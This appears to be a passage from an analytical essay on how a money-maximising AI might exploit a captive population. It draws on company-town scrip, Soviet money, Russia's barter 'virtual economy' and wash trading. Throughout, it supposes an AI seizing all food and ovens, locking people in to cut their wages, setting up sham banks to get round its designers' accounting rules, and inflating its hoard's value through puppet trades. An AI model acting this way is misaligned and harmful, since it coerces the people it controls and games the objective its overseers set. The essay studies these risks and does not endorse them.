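The AI can get the same result without a tax if it controls all the food. Suppose it takes over every oven and sack of flour, pays one token for a day's baking and sells bread for half a token a loaf. A baker needs 60 loaves a month, which cost 30 tokens, so he has to work all 30 days. He bakes 90 loaves and buys back 60, and the AI keeps the other 30. At any higher price, he can't earn enough to live. Some employers have run milder versions of this through company stores.

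A ration shop can make captives earn tokens without armed enforcement, because people who don't earn them will go hungry. This works fully only if the shop is the only source of food, since a baker with a hidden vegetable patch can work less. A tax doesn't require control of the food supply, because the collector can demand five tokens whatever people grow.

The tokens are also more like ordinary money, since everyone knows that one buys two loaves. Under a tax, a token protects its holder from punishment and buys whatever a neighbour will sell for it. But in both arrangements only the bakers need tokens, because the AI has no tax to pay and would gain nothing by shopping in its own store.

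### Why an issuer can't get rich by keeping its own money

This creates an accounting problem for the AI, which still has a trillion tokens in its vault. *Soft Currency Economics* (Mosler, 2024) defines fiat money as "a tax credit not backed by any tangible asset". A tax credit is worth having for someone who owes the tax, but the AI doesn't owe taxes to itself.

Innes reached a similar conclusion by treating money as a debt. According to Wray, he thought the essence of any credit is the holder's right to return it to the issuer to cancel what the holder owes. The AI must therefore accept its token from a baker who owes it a payment. Once the AI holds the token, it has a claim on itself that cancels its obligation, so the token adds nothing to its wealth.

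Some people dispute that state money is a debt. Wray (2016), in *American Colonial Currency*, quotes a critic, Lonergan, who says that accepting money in taxes does not make it the government's "liability". Even if Lonergan is right, the trillion tokens aren't wealth to the AI. It can make another token whenever it wants one, so the tokens in its vault don't let it buy anything it couldn't buy without them.

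Over a month, the AI pays the bakers 500 tokens and collects 500 back in tax, so it ends with as many as it started with. At a wage of one token a day, it has gained 500 days of work. Its real assets are that work, the ovens and its power to make the bakers owe it something next month.

A goal that counts units of money ignores all this, and so does one that values them at the latest price. At two days' work per token, the vault would be valued at two trillion days of work.

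The designers could tell the AI not to count money it issued itself. It would then need to hold claims on another party, but it might create that party, for instance by setting up a bank that was independent only on paper.

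## Company scrip: what a real captive market did to prices and wages

American coal companies once ran towns similar to the settlement of bakers. A company that opened a mine in a remote valley owned the houses, the land and the shop, and issued its own tokens. Some companies also hired the police, collected the rubbish and dispensed justice, according to a 2003 encyclopedia article by the economist Lawrence Boyd. In the early 1920s, between 65% and 80% of miners in Southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in such towns, compared with 10% to 20% in most of the Midwest.

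Economists who checked prices in company towns found that they were usually only a little higher than elsewhere. They still disagree about whether pay was lower. If captivity makes people easy to exploit, these towns should have had both high prices and low pay.

### How scrip worked

A 1911 report by the US Immigration Commission described the scrip system. Most mines in West Virginia paid wages once a month. A miner who needed food sooner could ask the pay clerk for scrip, up to the amount he had already earned, and the clerk charged it to his account. The scrip came in denominations from $1 to $10. When the miner or his wife bought something at the company store, the store clerk usually punched the amount out of the scrip. On payday, the company deducted the scrip, rent, medical fees, and charges for blasting powder and tool sharpening from the miner's wages, and paid him the rest in cash.

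Suppose a miner earns $60 in a month and draws $30 of it in scrip. After he pays $8 for rent, $1 for the doctor, and $5 for powder and tools, he gets $16 in cash. Some miners got nothing, according to e-WV, an online encyclopedia of West Virginia, and their pay envelopes were marked with a curling line that they called the "snake".

The company in this example needs only $16 in cash to pay a man who earned $60. It therefore has to raise less cash each month, holds less that thieves could steal, and never has to collect unpaid bills from its store's customers. Fishback (1986) argues in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?* that company stores survived partly because they made transactions cheaper in this way. At the stores of Stonega, a Virginia company, customers made 85% to 97% of their purchases with coupons or on a charge account. Prices were the same in scrip and in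 cash, so a miner had little reason to save his scrip.

Lumber companies used scrip too, and Wisconsin exempted them from its law requiring employers to pay wages in cash. Some of their scrip could buy lumber as well as groceries, which may have suited a settler who worked in the camps in winter and wanted to build a house.

This kind of scrip hardly circulated. It went from the pay clerk to the miner and then to the company store, which cancelled it by punching it. Unlike with ordinary money, only the company that issued it had to accept it.

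### What a dollar of scrip was worth

Historians seem to disagree about whether miners could turn scrip into dollars, but their accounts can both be right. Fishback describes scrip as an advance on wages, with miners receiving cash on payday, while e-WV says that companies would not buy their scrip back for cash. A miner who waited for payday got dollars for any wages he hadn't already drawn in scrip. Once he drew scrip, he had exchanged his claim on those dollars for a claim on the store's goods, and the company wouldn't reverse the exchange.

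The Immigration Commission found that individuals, saloons and independent storekeepers bought scrip for 65% to 85% of its face value. According to e-WV, traders bought scrip at a discount of 25% or more, and independent stores accepted it as payment at a discount of 10% to 30%.

A miner who sold $10 of scrip for $7.50 gave up the $10 in cash he could have had on payday. In effect, he borrowed $7.50 for at most a month and paid a third of that in interest. But the discount doesn't show that the company's goods were overpriced by the same amount. Fishback points out that miners often sold scrip because they wanted cash for services the company didn't sell.

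Some independent storekeepers used the scrip they had bought to buy goods from the company store, then stocked their own shelves with them. This meant the company was supplying its competitors at a discount, so many companies banned miners from transferring scrip. In 1925, West Virginia passed a law, written by coal lobbyists, that made scrip non-transferable.

A money-maximiser that cared about the mark-to-market value of its hoard would also want such a ban, since a single outside sale at a 25% discount would cut that value by a quarter.

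### Prices at the company store

Boyd reports that the US Coal Commission surveyed stores in mining districts in 1922 and found much smaller differences between company store and town prices than many people believe. ABA Journal's *King Coal's Violent Reign*, by contrast, says that company store prices were often two to three times higher than in town.

| Comparison | Difference in prices |
|---|---|
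| Company and independent stores, southern West Virginia | 4.2% higher at company stores |
| Company and independent stores, Alabama | 7% higher at company stores |
| New River mining district and the city of Charleston | about 9% higher in New River |
| Kanawha mining district and Charleston | about 5% higher in Kanawha |

In the other districts, prices were the same as in the nearest city or lower. Miners in southern West Virginia spent about 45% of their budgets on food, so paying 4.2% more for it would have added less than 2% to their total spending. Transport costs explained some of the price difference from Charleston. Fishback cites the Coal Commission's estimate that freight explained about half of the extra price of flour in part of the New River district, and 22% of the extra price of oats.

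But where a company kept out all independent stores, there was no independent store to compare with its own, so the survey is least informative about the most captive towns. The Immigration Commission thought that prices in some isolated communities were "much in excess of a legitimate profit", though it conceded that transport explained at least part of this. Fishback notes that its researchers recorded impressions of store prices rather than data.

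Blasting powder may have been a worse bargain than food. According to Boyd, Lynch (1914) found in *The West Virginia coal strike* that companies sold it to miners at an average markup of 62%. A markup is measured against what the seller paid and has to cover the store's running costs, so this figure isn't comparable with a 4.2% price difference between two shops. Still, miners couldn't do their job without powder, whereas they could grow some of their own vegetables.

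We can't tell from store prices alone whether miners were well off. The 1910 census found many mines that lost money on coal and stayed in business by selling things to their employees. Such a company might have paid generous wages or poor ones, and recovered part of them through its store. To find out which, we need to compare what the wages could buy with what the miner could have had elsewhere.

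### Why companies didn't charge more

Fishback's explanation is that the companies had to compete for miners. Suppose every mine in a valley pays $4 a day, and one of them raises its store prices so that a day's living costs 20 cents more. Its miners will leave for other mines unless it also raises their pay by 20 cents a day. A person's outside option is what they can do instead of accepting the trade on offer, and for these miners it was a job at another mine.

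Considerable evidence suggests that miners used their option to work elsewhere. Between 1910 and 1923, Stonega paid to bring in workers, but 16% to 37% of them, depending on the year, left without doing any work, often for other mines. One mine operator attracted workers when business was good by cutting his store prices "to the bone". *The Rise and Fall of Company Towns* (Singh, 2023) reports Fishback's finding that miners demanded about a dollar more in monthly wages for each extra dollar of monthly rent. Boyd cites another Fishback finding, that companies offering exceptional sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid about 3.4% less.

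Miners could also shop elsewhere without changing jobs. Coleman (2001), in *Coal Miners and Their Communities in Southern Appalachia, 1925-1941*, describes company towns in the New River Gorge that were as little as a mile apart, each with its own store. Farmers sold produce on the outskirts, and families ordered goods by mail from Sears. The railway, which was there because the company needed it to sell its coal, also let a miner's wife catch an early train to Charleston, shop there for the day and return the same evening.

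Debt could have kept miners from leaving, but most don't seem to have owed much. Fishback found that they were generally not in debt to the store, and Coleman cites a Virginia company whose outstanding debts averaged 2% of its sales between 1910 and 1947. Some companies, however, paid for new workers to travel to the mine and made them work off the cost. According to e-WV, before 1917 this led to "vicious incidents of debt peonage", or forced labour to repay a debt.

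Economists have tried to measure how much power the companies had over wages. Boal and Ransom, in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, take the value v that the last worker adds to output, subtract the wage w, and express the gap as a share of the wage. They call this the rate of exploitation. An employer that wants the most profit will choose a wage at which

(v − w) ÷ w = 1 ÷ ε.

Here ε is the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage of its workers that the employer loses if it cuts wages by 1%. Raising pay by 1% costs the employer 1% of w for each worker it already has, but attracts ε% more workers, and the employer gains v − w from each of them. The employer keeps raising pay until the cost equals the gain, which gives the formula. If a 1% cut would drive away 5% of the workers, the rate of exploitation is one-fifth, or 20%.

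Boal estimated in 1995 that if a West Virginia coal company cut wages by 1%, it would lose at least 2% of its workers within a year and most of them in the long run. With an ε of 2, the formula gives a rate of 50%, but only a company that ignored everything after the first year would choose that rate. For companies that planned ahead, Boal estimated a rate of no more than about 5%.

### Boyd's case that the towns did harm miners

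Boyd compared whole districts instead of neighbouring shops. He built a food price index from the Coal Commission's data and found that it was up to 15% lower in districts where few miners lived in company towns, such as those in Illinois and Ohio. Incomes there also tended to be higher. After adjusting for prices, he found that incomes were about 70% higher in a district like Illinois.

Most of this gap must have come from pay. If food in Illinois was the full 15% cheaper, miners there must have earned about 45% more in dollars to have a real income 70% higher. The index covers only food, which made up between 30% and 45% of a miner's budget. If other prices were the same everywhere, the gap in real income falls to between 50% and 55%, which is still large.

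Boyd suggests that miners moved easily within a district but not between districts. If so, his results are compatible with Fishback's and Boal's, because a miner who could move to the next company town could escape an unusually bad employer but not low pay throughout the region. Fishback disputes that miners were so confined, and points to substantial movement in and out of coal mining.

Unions make the comparison harder to interpret. Illinois miners had a strong union, while many West Virginia miners had none. Boal told Singh that the difference in pay between union and nonunion coalfields was "very large" by the mid-1920s, so unions could explain some of Boyd's 70%. But company towns were also good at keeping unions out. A miner who lost his job lost his house, and the company could usually end his lease at five days' notice. Companies evicted strikers and restricted who could visit. Company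 housing may therefore have done more than scrip to keep miners' pay low.

Limited evidence also suggests that the least mobile workers did worst. Boyd (1993), in *The economics of the coal company town*, used data from West Virginia counties for 1901 to 1910 to test whether wages were lower where a few companies did most of the hiring. Wages in those counties were lower for trackmen but not for miners. The trackmen were apparently boys and young men, who may have found it harder than grown men to move away.

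### Laws against scrip

Lawmakers mostly tried to ensure that workers got real money and could choose where to spend it. In England, laws against paying wages in goods, a practice known as truck, go back to about 1464. The Truck Act of 1831 made employers in many trades pay in coin. An 1887 amendment extended this to nearly all manual workers and barred employers from dismissing them over where they shopped. West Virginia's law of 1891 allowed scrip only as a promise to pay legal money, but nobody enforced it.

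The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to pay the minimum wage and overtime in cash or its equivalent. *Wage Payments Under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that scrip is not a proper means of payment, although employers may use it to keep count within a pay period. Employers may count goods from a company store towards wages, but only if the worker accepts them voluntarily, and normally at no more than they cost the employer. Explosives for mining don't count towards wages. FindLaw's *Payment in scrip or similar medium not authorized* states that scrip the worker hasn't spent by payday doesn't count either.

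Employers have occasionally used forms of pay similar to scrip since then. In 2008, Mexico's Supreme Court ordered Walmart's Mexican subsidiary to stop paying part of its employees' wages in vouchers that only Walmart accepted. In 2026, some AI companies were considering computing credits as part of employees' pay.

### A company town with no outside

Miners in company towns could get dollars on payday, shop elsewhere, and leave. The bakers might not have these protections, which an AI could remove one at a time.

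Suppose a mining company replaces the cash it pays on payday with more scrip. The scrip is then worth only what the company store will sell for it, and the store can halve the value of everyone's savings by doubling its prices. A miner could still quit, but he would have nothing he could spend in the next town. After the Civil War, some American plantations paid workers in scrip that only the plantation store accepted, which made it almost impossible to save enough money to leave.

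Next, the AI gets rid of the other shops. No survey measured what happened to prices in towns without other shops, but there is some evidence from when outside shops became easier to reach. According to e-WV, scrip declined as cars and mail-order sales broke the hold of company stores. Even a store with no competitors has to be careful about raising prices while workers can still leave. Fishback thinks higher wages may have compensated miners for higher store prices at isolated mines.

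Finally, the AI locks the gate, so a wage cut drives nobody away. ε falls to zero and 1 ÷ ε grows without limit. Competition no longer stops the AI from cutting wages, although the AI still has to keep its workers alive if it wants them to work.

Professional baseball gives some idea of how much this matters. Until 1976, a "reserve clause" in players' contracts bound each player to one team. Boal and Ransom report estimates of the rate of exploitation for this period ranging from 100% to 600%, meaning players received between a half and a seventh of the value they added. When a rival league appeared, salaries rose rapidly. When the dominant league bought out the rival or merged with it, salaries usually fell by about half. After 1976, players with at least six years' experience could negotiate with other teams, and by 1989 the estimated rate of exploitation was close to zero. Even under the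 reserve clause, players weren't fully captive, since they could quit baseball and do something else.

Suppose each of the AI's 100 bakers makes 3 loaves a day and needs 2. If they could move to another settlement and keep 2.8, the AI would have to let them keep at least that much, so it could take at most 0.2 loaves from each, or 20 a day in total. If it locked the gate so they couldn't leave, it could take 100 a day, and the rate of exploitation would rise from about 7% to 50%. If the AI then gave them better ovens, and each baker made 14 loaves a day but still kept only 2, the rate would reach 600%, as high as the highest estimate for baseball.

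Paying captives in real money doesn't solve this. Freedom United's *Former ICE detainees win settlement in decade-old forced labor case* (2026) describes a lawsuit against GEO Group, a private prison company, by former immigration detainees who said it forced them to work under threat for as little as $1 a day. GEO settled just before the trial, so no jury ruled on the claim. The detainees did not object to the currency, since a dollar earned in detention is worth as much as any other.

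We can't infer from the coal towns how badly a fully closed settlement would treat its people, because every coal company had to persuade workers to come from somewhere else and sold its coal to customers it didn't control. An AI might do neither. Store prices wouldn't reveal much either, because an AI that doubled both wages and prices would leave the bakers as well off as before, apart from any savings. People in a coal town could learn what scrip was worth from the saloon keeper who bought it for 75 cents on the dollar, but people in a closed settlement would have to ask the AI.

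## Command economies: money kept in use while planners allocate the goods

A coal company could print scrip and own the only store in the valley, but it still had to buy flour and sell coal at prices it didn't control. The Soviet state faced far fewer such limits. It owned practically all production outside farming, set most prices and wages, and had a monopoly on foreign exchange. According to Sutela's *Monetary System, Soviet*, the early Marxists expected money to die away under such a system. But the state kept paying wages in roubles, and factories kept paying one another for steel that planners had already assigned to them.

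### Two kinds of rouble

The Soviet Union effectively had two currencies with the same name. Households used cash, while state enterprises paid one another by transfers between accounts at the State Bank (Garvy 1977, *Payments and Financial Flows*). Enterprises could withdraw cash for almost nothing except wages.

Cash usually returned to the State Bank after one purchase, much as scrip returned to the coal company. A worker might spend his wages on a coat at a state shop, which had to deposit nearly all its takings at the bank every day. Before returning to the bank, some notes passed through markets where farmers sold food from their private plots.

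To avoid shortages, planners had to balance the two sides of an equation:

household income = consumer goods at official prices + what people wanted to save.

Planners controlled how much money households had to spend by limiting each enterprise's payroll. They controlled the total price of consumer goods partly through a turnover tax, which they could set separately for each product, high enough that people wouldn't try to buy more than there was. Households had some choice, such as buying a coat instead of a radio, but planners had no workable way to use those choices to decide what to make next.

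Enterprises had much less choice. A shoe factory with a million roubles in its account couldn't simply order more leather. Garvy (1977), in *Money in a Centrally Directed Economy*, describes how ministries specified what inputs each enterprise would get and from whom, where its output would go, and at what price. The factory couldn't use its roubles to buy leather that the plan had given to another factory. If the plan had assigned it the leather, a shortage of money wasn't supposed to prevent delivery, because planners could not let that interfere with output targets.

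Economists call money passive when it only records allocations decided by other means. *Money in the Soviet Administrative Command Economy* (Nakamura, 2010) defines passive money by two conditions. Outside household shopping, money alone was never enough to obtain resources, because the buyer also needed official permission. But whenever resources moved, money moved with them.

Planners kept this kind of money because it was useful for bookkeeping. They couldn't add tonnes of steel to pairs of shoes, but they could add up the prices. The bank could also use payments to check deliveries, since a missing payment often meant missing steel. Garvy calls these payment records the only overall day-to-day check on the economy. An AI that could see what was in every warehouse would not need that check.

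Nakamura doubts that Soviet money was ever completely passive. If it had no effect on resources, officials would have had no reason to worry about its stability, but they feared that people with too much cash would cause queues and feed the black market. If planners revised a plan to prevent this, money would have influenced that plan. Nakamura's statistical tests found no significant relation between money and real production, but did find that the barrier between cash and enterprise deposits worked. The tests cover only the legal economy, so they leave out the transactions where cash probably mattered most.

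The barrier failed during the reforms of the late 1980s, when enterprises found ways to turn their deposits into cash. Sutela counts this among the causes of the Soviet collapse.

### Soft budgets and shortages

Passive money also changed how managers behaved. The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained this with the idea of a soft budget constraint. A household that must stop spending when its money runs out has a hard budget constraint, while an enterprise that expects somebody else, usually the state, to cover its losses has a soft one. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes softness as a matter of degree, with the constraint becoming softer as the enterprise thinks a rescue more likely. The rescue can be a subsidy, a tax exemption or an easy loan.

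Suppose a mill manager is deciding whether to order extra grain that would lose the mill 100 roubles. If the manager thinks the state will cover the loss with probability q, the expected cost to the mill is

(1 − q) × 100 roubles.

If there is no chance of a rescue, the mill's expected loss is the full 100 roubles. If the manager is 90% sure of a rescue, it is only 10 roubles, and if a rescue is certain, the grain is free. The manager might as well order the grain in case it is useful, and doubling its price would hardly change that decision.

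When every enterprise reasons this way, there is never enough grain. In the economist Gérard Roland's summary of the argument, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), loss-making state enterprises never shut down, so they kept demanding more inputs and barely responded to prices, which led to shortages throughout the economy. Garvy adds that enterprises tended to spend spare money on stockpiling materials. This made sense for each enterprise, because it might not be able to get the materials later, but it left less for everyone else.

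### How money loses value at a fixed price

In a market economy, too much money usually leads to higher prices. A planner can forbid this, but the money still loses purchasing power.

Suppose the AI pays its 100 bakers one token for each loaf they bake, or 300 tokens a day. It keeps 60 loaves and sells the other 240 back to them at a fixed price of one token. The bakers have 60 tokens left over each day, so after 100 days they have saved 6,000 tokens, which are worth 6,000 loaves at the official price. But the AI already sells all the bread it offers, so the bakers as a group could not get any more by spending their savings.

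If the AI let the price move, 1.25 tokens a loaf would be enough to balance a day's wages with a day's bread. If the bakers then brought all their savings and that day's wages to the shop on one day, the price would jump to about 26 tokens. If the price is instead fixed at one token, a baker might spend two hours queuing for a loaf, bribe the shopkeeper, or buy one for three tokens from somebody who got there early.

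Sutela lists queuing, barter and bribery as ways Soviet households got goods that money alone couldn't buy. Officials had access to shops that were closed to the public, so an official's rouble could buy more than a miner's. Households could legally buy food at farmers' markets, where it was easier to find, but during the Second World War it usually cost considerably more there than in state shops.

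Queues and bribes wouldn't matter to an AI that values its hoard at the latest official price, because they don't change that price. An AI that wanted the bakers to work would have more of a problem. Soviet citizens who couldn't spend their money put less effort into earning it, and bakers with 6,000 useless tokens might do the same unless the AI taxed the tokens away.

### Money that people couldn't spend

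Economists call these unspendable savings a monetary overhang:

overhang = money people hold − money they would willingly hold at current prices.

The first quantity is fairly easy to count, but the second is a guess, because a bank book doesn't show whether its owner is saving for old age or can't find a refrigerator to buy.

The Soviet government faced a large cash overhang after the war. Garvy describes how analysts estimated it by comparing the cash in circulation with the amount needed to pay wages for one pay period. They found ten times as much cash as needed, so by this measure nine-tenths of it was overhang. The method assumes that people had no good reason to keep any cash past their next payday, an assumption that suited the government because it wanted to take the excess away.

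In December 1947, without warning, the government exchanged old notes for new ones at ten to one. It chose the end of a pay period, when people were likely to have the least cash. Wages stayed the same, so a worker who had spent everything lost nothing, but a farmer who had hidden 10,000 roubles at home received only 1,000. According to Nakamura, savings deposits below 3,000 roubles kept their full value, those between 3,000 and 10,000 lost a third, and larger ones lost half. Enterprise deposits also kept their value. An AI that replaced the bakers' tokens could likewise preserve the value of the money in its own vault.

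A new overhang grew in the 1980s. According to *Monetary Circulation in the Soviet Union during the Late 1980s*, household money incomes rose by 78 billion roubles in total from 1981 to 1985, then by 41.4 billion in 1988, 63.8 billion in 1989 and 83 billion in 1990.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much excess money people could have accumulated. If incomes had kept rising at the earlier pace of 15.6 billion roubles a year, households would have received about 26 billion less in 1988, 74 billion less in 1989 and 141 billion less in 1990, or roughly 240 billion less in total. All of this would have been overhang if the supply of consumer goods at official prices had grown only at the earlier pace and nobody had wanted to save more. The true figure for those three years would be lower to the extent that shops sold more, prices rose or people chose to save, and higher if supplies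 grew more slowly than before. Any overhang from before 1988 would add to the total. The estimate is therefore reliable only to the order of magnitude, hundreds of billions of roubles rather than tens.

North Korea tried a reform similar to the 1947 one on 30 November 2009. The government replaced 100 old won with one new won and at first let each household exchange only 100,000 old won in cash. A trader with a million won at home could exchange only a tenth of it, and the rest became worthless. The government raised the limit after people protested, but many market traders still lost most of their savings. It also restricted markets and banned the use of foreign currency. Prices soared, food became harder to buy, and within a few months the government had to let the markets reopen. The state could cancel the old money in a day, but that didn't make people trust the new money, and it still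 needed the traders to supply food.

### Factories that destroyed value

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many Russian factories kept running even though their products were worth less than what went into them. In their 1998 article *Russia's virtual economy*, Gaddy and Ickes argued that much of the country was pretending that these factories added value. By then, more than half of payments among industrial enterprises were made in barter. A government commission found that the largest companies had paid 80% of the federal taxes they owed, but only 8% in cash. In the city of Chelyabinsk, construction companies paid off their tax debts by building a subway, while hospitals and schools were in disrepair and teachers went unpaid.

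*A Simple Four-Sector Model of Russia's "Virtual" Economy* (Gaddy and Ickes, 1998) uses an example to show how the pretence worked. Households supply a factory with labour worth 100 roubles, and the gas company Gazprom supplies it with gas worth 100. The factory turns these into goods worth 100, so it destroys half the value of its inputs. But it prices the goods at 300, and Gazprom and the government accept that price. The only tax is a 100% tax on value added, and the government owes the revenue to households as pensions.

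The factory now appears to have added 100 roubles of value, so it owes 100 in tax, as well as 100 to Gazprom and 100 to its workers. It settles these debts as follows:

1. It gives a third of its goods to Gazprom, officially worth 100, and has paid for its gas in full.
2. It gives another third to the government and has paid its tax in full.
3. It has to pay its workers in cash, because they can't live on its goods. It sells the last third on the real market, gets 33 roubles, and still owes them 67.
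4. Gazprom owes 100 in tax, so it passes its third of the goods to the government.
5. The government sells its two-thirds for 67 roubles and pays that out in pensions. It had promised 200, so it still owes 133.

Households end up with 33 roubles in wages and 67 in pensions. Under the model's assumptions, these 100 roubles are just enough for them to survive, so the cycle can repeat the next year.

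If everyone admitted that the goods were worth 100, the factory could pay, say, 50 to its workers and 50 to Gazprom, which would pass its share to the government for pensions. The table compares the two versions.

| In roubles | Goods priced at 300 | Goods priced at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 400 | 200 |
| Total profits | 200 | 0 |
| GDP | 300 | 100 |
| Income promised to households | 300 | 200 |
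| Income households receive | 100 | 100 |
| Total unpaid debts | 200 | 200 |

The false price triples GDP without giving anybody another rouble to spend. Few people would want to correct it, though, because that would halve official pensions, reveal that the factory is bankrupt and leave Gazprom with an unpaid tax bill. Stricter tax collection wouldn't help, since the goods would still sell for only 100 roubles. In the first quarter of 1998, the Russian tax service collected slightly over five billion roubles more in cash, and the wages enterprises owed their workers rose by almost exactly the same amount.

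A money-maximiser could use this trick to run an economy with enormous recorded sales and very poor people, but it would still have to supply something of real value. Gazprom's gas was the real source of what households lived on. If the company had sold the gas elsewhere for 100 roubles and paid its tax, households could have had the same income without working. The model also depends on an outside buyer who pays cash for the factory's goods. A sealed settlement would have no such buyer, so the AI would have to provide people with food itself.

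### Was the pretence real?

The economist Dalia Marin (2004) doubted that illusion explained the barter. In *Law in Transition and Development*, she asked why Gazprom, which had something valuable to sell, would choose to subsidise everybody else. She also tested Gaddy and Ickes's idea on 165 barter deals from a 1997 survey of 55 firms in Ukraine. If they were right, manufacturers should have received inflated prices in barter, at the expense of energy and raw materials companies.

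In about 74% of the deals, the seller charged the same price in barter as in cash. When resource companies sold to manufacturers, the manufacturers did about 7% worse than they would have at cash prices, the opposite of what the theory predicted. In most industries, firms gained from barter when selling and lost when buying. Marin explains barter as a form of credit. Buyers had no cash and banks wouldn't lend to them, so sellers supplied goods now, accepted other goods later, and charged for the wait.

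Ickes objected that Ukraine, unlike Russia, has little oil and gas, so nobody should expect its energy sector to subsidise its factories. Marin (2004), in *The Vanishing Barter Economy in Russia*, replied that Ukraine got cheap energy anyway, because Russia needed its pipelines. In 1997, Russia charged Ukraine about 30% less for oil than it charged the rest of the world. Ickes also questioned whether anyone could tell the buyer from the seller when both sides hand over goods. Marin answered that the firms rarely had trouble, because in more than half the deals one side delivered first and waited for payment.

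Her evidence counts against the claim that firms used barter mainly to disguise prices, but it is weaker evidence against hidden subsidies in general. She compared barter prices with cash prices for the same goods, so if an energy company charged a factory the same low price in cash and in barter, her test would show no difference.

Barter's later decline didn't settle the dispute. According to one survey of Russian firms, it fell from 54% of payments in mid-1998 to less than 10% of industrial firms' receipts in early 2003. Marin credits the banks, which had been lending to the government and began lending to firms after the financial crisis of August 1998. Gaddy and Ickes (2001), in *The Virtual Economy and Economic Recovery in Russia*, say the essence of the virtual economy was the transfer of value from productive industries to wasteful ones, not barter, and that this transfer continued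 after a weaker rouble and higher oil prices made cash more plentiful. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes their theory harder to test, since a transfer can take place through barter, cash, unpaid taxes or cheap gas.

Whoever was right about Russia, the example with the 300-rouble goods shows that accounts can balance, and everyone can meet or acknowledge their debts, while the prices in those accounts are wrong by a factor of three.

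### Can planners find the right prices?

In the Russian example, the outside market showed that the factory's goods were worth 100 roubles. A planner who controlled the whole economy would have no such market. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether such a planner could find the right prices without one.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate by claiming that rational planning was impossible under socialism. Suppose a planner can build an oven out of steel or brick. To choose sensibly, the planner has to know what else people could do with the steel, bricks and labour, and needs a common unit to compare those uses. Market prices provide one. But if the state owns all the steel, bricks and ovens, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. The planner can write down a number for each, but Mises thought the number would be arbitrary.

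Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and a socialist, answered in 1936 that planners could find prices by trial and error. They would announce a price for each good and tell managers to treat it as given and produce as cheaply as possible. If a good ran short, they would raise its price, and if it piled up, they would lower it. In symbols,

new price = old price + a × (amount wanted − amount available),

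where a is a positive number that determines how quickly they adjust. The AI could do this with its bread. At one token, the bakers want 300 loaves and the shop has 240, so the AI raises the price a little each day until it reaches 1.25 and the queue disappears. The AI has set every price, but the bakers' choices told it which price to set.

The Soviet system did not fairly test Lange's proposal, because Soviet planners mostly didn't change prices in response to shortages. Kornai's argument is a stronger objection than the Soviet record. If managers expect the state to cover their losses, they will ask for grain at any price, so a shortage of grain no longer shows that grain is valuable. Lange's planners would have to let enterprises fail, or at least convince managers that they would.

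Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that much of the knowledge that matters for production is local and temporary, such as which oven is about to break or which cart is going home half empty. The people on the spot know these things but can't easily report them all to a central office. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises if a new use for it appears or a mine closes, and people all over the world use less tin without having to know why.

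A very capable AI with a camera over every oven would know much more than the Soviet planning office, so Hayek's argument is weaker against it. It might still not know how much a baker would give up for an extra hour in bed, because the baker may not know until somebody makes an offer. If the AI needs the bakers' decisions to find that out, it has a practical reason to let them trade, but if it can predict those decisions perfectly, it can work out the prices without a market.

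### Money and perfect records

Economists have also shown formally why perfect records would remove the need for money. *The Technological Role of Fiat Money* (Kocherlakota, 1998) starts with an example of three people. John has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants apples but has no bananas, so he pays John money for them, which John uses to buy bananas from George.

The money is useless in itself. It only shows George that John has already given something up. If George could see a complete record of who had given what to whom, he could give John the bananas on that evidence instead, and nobody would need money. Kocherlakota, adapting Milton Friedman's line about inflation, concludes that money is "always and everywhere a mnemonic phenomenon", meaning an aid to memory.

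The general argument is that a full history of transactions, visible to everybody, could replace the money in any economy. People would keep an imaginary balance for one another that goes up when a person gives and down when they receive, and a person with a low balance would get less. Since this balance can copy whatever the money did, people can achieve every outcome they could achieve with money. *Money is Memory* (1996) proves this for a large class of economies where people can't bind themselves to keep promises. A full record can sometimes also support outcomes that money can't, because cash shows how much a person has left but not how they got it.

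The argument has an important exception, because some people are better off if others can't see everything. Kocherlakota imagines somebody with an inherited risk of heart disease. An insurer that could see all their medical purchases might work out the risk and refuse to cover them. It could learn much less from the amount of money they carry.

The record also has to be visible to everybody. If an AI secretly knows every trade, the bakers still need tokens, because a baker needs some way to show a stranger that he did his share. Tokens would become useless if the AI published the record, or if it used the record to tell people what to hand over and punished anyone who refused. Kocherlakota notes that in the economies he studies, neither money nor memory allows any further improvement if an outside authority can enforce who gets what.

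An AI that wanted to keep money useful could delay publishing the public record of trades. *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment* (Kocherlakota and Wallace, 1996) studies an economy that has both money and a public record that people see only after a delay. If the AI published Monday's trades on Friday, a baker who had worked on Monday would still want money to spend on Tuesday.

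People may also want tokens even when they have a good record of past behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Money is more than memory* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020), money removed people's incentive to take from others without giving anything back, but a record of past behaviour did not, although in theory the two should have worked equally well. People might therefore go on using tokens for longer than they would in theory, which would help an AI that wanted willing users but would not give it a reason to need them.

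Whether planners would need money depends largely on how many of them there are. Many independent AIs trading with one another would probably still use prices and some kind of money, because none of them would be likely to see everyone's records or control everyone's goods. A single AI that did all the planning could allocate every loaf of bread directly. It might still pay the bakers in tokens each morning and collect the tokens each night, but only because its goal was to have money.

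## Puppet counterparties and sham trades

An AI that only wants a high marked value, meaning the value of its hoard at the latest price, doesn't need the bakers. It can trade with puppets, which look like independent customers but do whatever it tells them. The puppets can't bake, but the AI only needs them to agree to a price.

People have tried this with shares and cryptocurrencies, and some of them became very rich on paper.

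### How to trade with yourself

A wash trade takes five steps:

1. One person gets control of two accounts.
2. They choose a price.
3. One account offers to sell at that price, and the other offers to buy the same quantity.
4. The exchange matches the two orders and records a trade.
5. Anyone who values the asset at its latest price now applies the new price to the whole holding.

Suppose a man owns a million shares that last sold for $1 each. He sells 100 of them to himself at $10. He has moved $1,000 from one of his accounts to another and still owns a million shares, but their value at the last sale price has risen from $1 million to $10 million.

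The AI can do the same with two puppets, Alice and Bob. Alice gives Bob one token, and Bob promises her a million loaves. Bob doesn't own an oven, but he will never have to deliver because Alice will never ask for the bread. At that price, the AI's trillion tokens are worth a million trillion loaves, though the settlement still bakes only 300 a day.

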